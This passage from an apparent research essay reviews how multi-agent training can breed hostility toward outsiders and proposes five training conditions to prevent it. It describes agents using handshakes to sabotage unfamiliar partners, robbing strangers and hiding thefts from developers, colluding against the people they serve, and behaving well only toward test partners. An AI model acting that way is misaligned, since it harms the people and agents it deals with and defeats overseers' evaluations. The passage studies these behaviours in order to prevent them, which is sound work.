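| Conditions | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
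| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal agents survived most reliably across conditions. Universal agents survived in at least half the runs under every condition. But kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful, and they also survived most often when the researchers repeated those runs with two other language models. The kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. Like the ethnocentric agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, they benefited from outsiders that kept helping them.

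Kin-focused agents died out in all four runs with scarce food and all four with less communication. In this simulation, scarcity hurt the agents that looked after only their own, whereas in Seltzer's model of herders it intensified conflict between tribes. With so few runs, the exact counts could easily have been different.

When food was scarce, selfish agents occasionally killed one another, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and was a dangerous competitor. Because attacker and victim were the same type, these killings are not evidence of hostility toward a different type. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish agents pre-emptively. Those victims were both outsiders to the family and a threat, and without a comparison to equally threatening relatives, we can't tell whether being outsiders contributed to the attacks.

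The simulation has families but no labelled groups, and no strangers arrive from another population. The researchers also specified in the prompts whom each type of agent should care about. Selection could make kin-focused agents more or less common, but it couldn't make them more hostile to outsiders than their instructions did.

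## Training conditions that prevent hostility

A developer can stop selection from favouring hostility by making any one of premises 1 to 4 false. Five training conditions could do this.

| Condition | Premise it breaks | Evidence in artificial agents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score agents against a fixed standard | 1 | Learning agents, but without lasting groups | Robbery can still pay |
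| Mix partners across groups and lineages | 1 | Simple simulations; with learning agents, only less incompatibility | Teams lose useful private habits |
| Reward gains made jointly with outsiders | 3 | Learning agents, but without labelled groups | Defectors exploit the agents |
| Remove or scramble recognition cues | 2 | Learning agents and language models | Agents also lose a way to spot real threats |
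| Select against harm to outsiders | 4 | Theory only | The developer has to see the harm |

No training condition guarantees premise 5 is false, because nobody can train an agent with every stranger it will meet. Developers can only test how agents behave with unfamiliar partners.

### Scoring against a fixed standard

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on versions of the Harvest and Cleanup games described earlier, again with a beam that took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from the agent it hit. Agents rewarded only for their own points fired so often at first that their scores were negative, but they soon learned to stop.

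The beam would have been worth firing under relative scoring, in which training rewards an agent's lead over the average score of the other 29 agents in its population. A hit would have increased that lead by 50/29, or about 1.7 points, while firing would have reduced it by 1 point. McKee and colleagues did not test relative scoring, so this comparison is theoretical.

Their agents stopped hurting one another but did not learn to cooperate. They kept stripping the orchard bare in one game and neglecting the river in the other. Under a fixed standard, an agent can also still gain by robbing others, as in the four-agent example. Relative scoring can return indirectly if a developer gives every agent in a shared environment an absolute score and then keeps the top five.

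### How private conventions arise

Mixing partners targets premise 1 by breaking up the groups. If a developer keeps redrawing the teams from the whole population, as DeepMind did for capture the flag, no team lasts long enough to be copied. Simple simulations support this. Prejudice stayed low in Whitaker and colleagues' model when agents mostly met outsiders, and migration made fighters rarer in the war model. Experiments with learning agents have mostly tested the narrower question of whether mixing prevents incompatibility.

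Incompatibility can make it advantageous to exclude outsiders. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates incompatibility with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both score. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

In self-play, an agent and its copy soon settle on one of the nine 1-point levers. Separate training runs can settle on different levers, so agents from two runs match only one time in nine.

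| Training method | Average score with a copy | Average score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The difference between the two scores is the self-play to cross-play gap, which *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes as the usual sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. If an agent trained through self-play could choose its partners, it would score higher by refusing strangers, even though it had not been selected for refusing them.

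Other-Play changes the partner. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the method randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the copy's version of the game. It looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $J$ is the expected score. With the nine equal levers shuffled, a 1-point lever pays 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that a stranger can also pick out, so the agent learns to pull it.

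The loss is far smaller in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents from ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other runs. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours during training, agents still averaged 23.93 with themselves, and their average with agents from other runs rose to 15.32. Adding a task in which agents predicted which of their own cards were playable raised the average across runs to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club then played with two bots, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with one from self-play.

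Shuffling cannot remove every private convention. Some of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a clearer example, a lever game with two rounds. After two players match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. The two plans score equally under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will not match one that switches.

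### Partners trained to be different

An alternative to avoiding conventions is to train an agent with partners that use many different ones. This requires creating those partners first, and an obvious way to do so turned out to produce saboteurs.

To find new strategies, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, rewarded each new agent for scoring well with its own copy and badly with the agents they had already trained. This kind of reward can also encourage sabotage. Suppose an agent earns 2 points with its copy, and the developer subtracts whatever it earns with an outsider. The agent's total is 0 if it also earns 2 with the outsider, but more than 2 if it sabotages the game and pushes that score below zero.

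Some agents found this shortcut. In one game, two players on a beam score by landing on the same spot, and stepping off ends the game with a large penalty. A player stepped off in 16% of the games between a new agent and an older one. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to handshakes, which are actions an agent uses to test who its partner is. In a cooking game, for example, an agent might put a plate down in an odd place, then cooperate if its partner picks the plate up and ruin the game if the partner doesn't.

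Of these experiments, this one comes closest to breeding hostility toward outsiders in learning agents. The agents cooperated with a partner or sabotaged it depending on how it had been trained, and the sabotage lowered the score that both players shared. But the developers had directly rewarded this behavior, so the experiment shows that learning agents can acquire such a habit but provides little evidence of how often it would arise without that reward.

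The remedy, called mixed-play, targets premise 2. A practice game starts with a random mixture of moves from games with insiders and games with outsiders. At a random moment it becomes an ordinary game with an insider, and the agent earns its normal reward from then on. The agent can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that its partner is an outsider, so sabotage risks lowering its own score. With mixed-play, no agent stepped off the beam. Too much mixed-play made the new agent copy the old one exactly in 24% of games, which defeated the purpose of looking for new strategies.

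Sarkar and colleagues then trained a final agent on all the conventions they had found, and 25 people played the cooking game with it. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained the same way without mixed-play and 2.08 for one trained through self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general way to prevent sabotage. An agent may still try to lower its partner's score, but its policy has to be a best reply to some possible partner. An action that loses both players a point whatever the partner does is never a best reply, so the rule forbids it.

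In principle, an agent could still use a handshake to recognize its own kind and sabotage any partner that fails it, because playing perfectly with its own kind is enough to satisfy the rule. Lauffer and colleagues report that their method eliminated the sabotage in practice. The rule does not prevent exploitation, however. In a zero-sum game, exploiting the other side is the best reply, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

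### Coordination with strangers in 2026

Language models can reason about a stranger before they meet one, but this has not always helped. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

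Signalling with the light earns 0 points on average if two strangers are equally likely to read it the same way or opposite ways, while removing the wall always earns 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" but GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each model explained that its own reading was the natural one. When Hayler and colleagues gave both sides the same short statement of general principles for coordinating, the agents consistently removed the wall for the guaranteed 5 points.

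Later the same month, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got much better results with newer models. They asked each model to write a program that would play well with independently written programs, and gave it two hours to revise the program by testing it against itself. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, older self-play agents had averaged 145 points with their own copies and −81 with agents from other runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with their own copies and 172 with programs from other runs. Programs by different companies' models also worked together.

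Whether greater ability closed the gap depended on the objective the developer chose. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise their score with their own copies, the stronger models produced larger gaps, because they were better at inventing private conventions.

Their Hanabi results bear on a serious objection to all mixing, that a larger in-group only moves the border.

| Agent | With its own copy | With the same method, trained separately | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows players' written conventions |
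|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more varied choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by that program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The second row supports the objection. Rewarding agents for keeping their choices varied almost entirely removed the gap between separately trained agents, but they still failed with the bot that followed human conventions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* therefore proposes pairing agents from different implementations of a method, not just from different runs of the same code.

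The last two rows are the best reply. An agent can work with others who follow different conventions if someone tells it what those conventions are. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tries a different method, in which agents track what their partner is attending to and settle on a shared choice during play. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that their models may coordinate partly because of what they all learned before the experiment, so an outsider without that background could still be left out.

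Neither reply addresses hostility that benefits the hostile team. If a developer compares teams with each other, merging ten teams into two strengthens the incentive to harm rivals, because a team gains more from harming a rival when there are fewer teams. To remove the incentive, the developer has to keep moving agents between teams so that no team lasts.

### Hiding the cues

Hiding labels removed the bias in most of the models Chen tested, but agents can find other cues. The Southampton programs recognised each other by their opening moves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling language models how similar they are to another agent can lead them to cooperate. In one version, the only evidence of similarity was how closely the two agents' answers had matched on an earlier test.

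This kind of cue does not always help insiders. When Hayler and colleagues told agents that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 became overconfident about its signal. In the role of Alice, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%.

Since a developer can't hide every cue, it is safer to make cues unreliable, as mixed-play does. The developer could shuffle labels between rounds, or train agents with strangers that know the handshake. An agent that discriminated would then keep misidentifying other agents. This should work for cues the developer has thought of, but there is little evidence about other cues. The method suits cues of lineage better than proof of identity, because an agent sometimes needs to know who it is dealing with. For example, an assistant needs to be able to tell its user from an impostor.

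### Melting Pot and rewards for joint gains

Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, measures how trained agents get on with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Developers train agents in 21 game worlds, and about 85 test scenarios then place those agents in the same worlds with agents they have never met. The agents being tested are the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests. A third kind of test fills the world with copies of one agent to show what happens if every agent behaves as it does.

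The main score is the average return of the agents being tested. It leaves out the strangers' returns, so agents could score well by robbing strangers. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' returns separately, as a hint of how the agents might affect people.

They compared agents that trained for their own reward with "prosocial" agents that trained for the whole group's average reward. This is close to the third condition, rewarding joint gains, though the prosocial agents shared rewards only with their training partners. Strangers that had played no part in training still did better on average around the prosocial agents.

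The prosocial agents themselves usually did worse than the selfish ones. They had met only cooperators, and in some games defectors exploited them. But in the game where somebody has to clean the river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

Concern for others can also cause problems in groups without defectors. In McKee and colleagues' version of Harvest, groups of pure altruists collected 1,553 points in total, compared with 588 for selfish groups. But most of the altruists stood back while a few took nearly everything. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the altruistic groups scored 0.29 and the selfish groups 0.90. In the river game, groups whose members cared about others to different degrees, but strongly on average, collected more in total and had more equal shares than groups of pure altruists.

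The best defense against exploitation is for an agent to base cooperation on a partner's conduct instead of its group membership, for example by cooperating first and withdrawing if the partner defects. The agent would need to meet defectors in training, including some from its own lineage, or it might learn to treat strangers as likely defectors.

### What followed Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warned that without tests of generalisation, apparent progress may just be agents overfitting to one another. The Melting Pot test suite grew to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, and 23 teams entered a contest using it. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the top entries were more likely to do well where cooperation was not needed. The winner hard-coded behaviour for particular worlds. Some lower-scoring entries seemed to be better cooperators, so a high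 rank was poor evidence of good conduct toward strangers.

A 2024 contest applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents from 25 teams, which haggled, formed alliances and organised strikes with unfamiliar characters. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, the average score was 0.43. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model that is now well out of date, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

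*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. The models often worked out the rules, but every team eventually exhausted the orchard in Harvest. When five different models played together in Cleanup, one cooperative agent kept the river clean, which lowered its own score. In Harvest, one agent's restraint was not enough to save the apples. The exploitation of cooperators seen among the simple learning agents of 2021 therefore persists in newer models.

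None of these tests isolates hostility, because none includes a membership swap. Melting Pot would come closer if researchers replaced some of the strangers with equally capable insiders and compared the two groups' rewards.

### Selecting against harm

The most direct way to prevent hostility is to make harm to outsiders count against an agent, as people in Puerto Rico apparently did by destroying aggressive hives. For artificial agents, the support for this method is theoretical, and the theory has a limitation. In the four-agent example, A's team wins when A robs B. Suppose the developer now deducts points from A's team in proportion to B's loss.

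| Deduction per point B loses | A and D after robbing B | B and C | Team copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 100 | A and D |
| 1 point | 110 | 100 | A and D |
| 2 points | 94 | 100 | B and C |

When agents are scored against each other, a deduction equal to the damage fails, because the robbery still lowers the rival's score. With a fixed standard, any deduction above 14/16 of a point per point of damage would make robbery a net loss, since A gains 14 points and B loses 16. The conditions therefore work better together. The calculation assumes that the developer sees every theft. If half go unnoticed, the deduction has to double to have the same average effect, and agents that are good at hiding thefts gain an advantage.

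Agents that never harm one another might still act together against the people they serve. The Hugging Face attack and the drop in reporting during Avalon-M1's training make this a practical concern. Chirra and colleagues' programs coordinated with strangers without prior agreement, and agents could use the same skill to collude. The best response is to count people among the outsiders whose losses reduce the score, and to reward agents for refusing or reporting harmful joint plans. This should let agents cooperate without becoming complicit in harm, but the case for it is also theoretical.

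Agents may also learn to behave well only toward the strangers that developers use in tests. Several entrants in the Concordia contest told the organisers that their agents had scored markedly higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Developers can guard against this by keeping some strangers out of training, building them by other methods, and replacing them once their results have influenced a design. Chirra and colleagues did something similar with game worlds. They designed two new kitchens to test their programs, which worked there too. New strangers are harder to supply than new game worlds. Guo and colleagues can draw on tens of millions of sets of hidden rules, but their mixed team had only five models.
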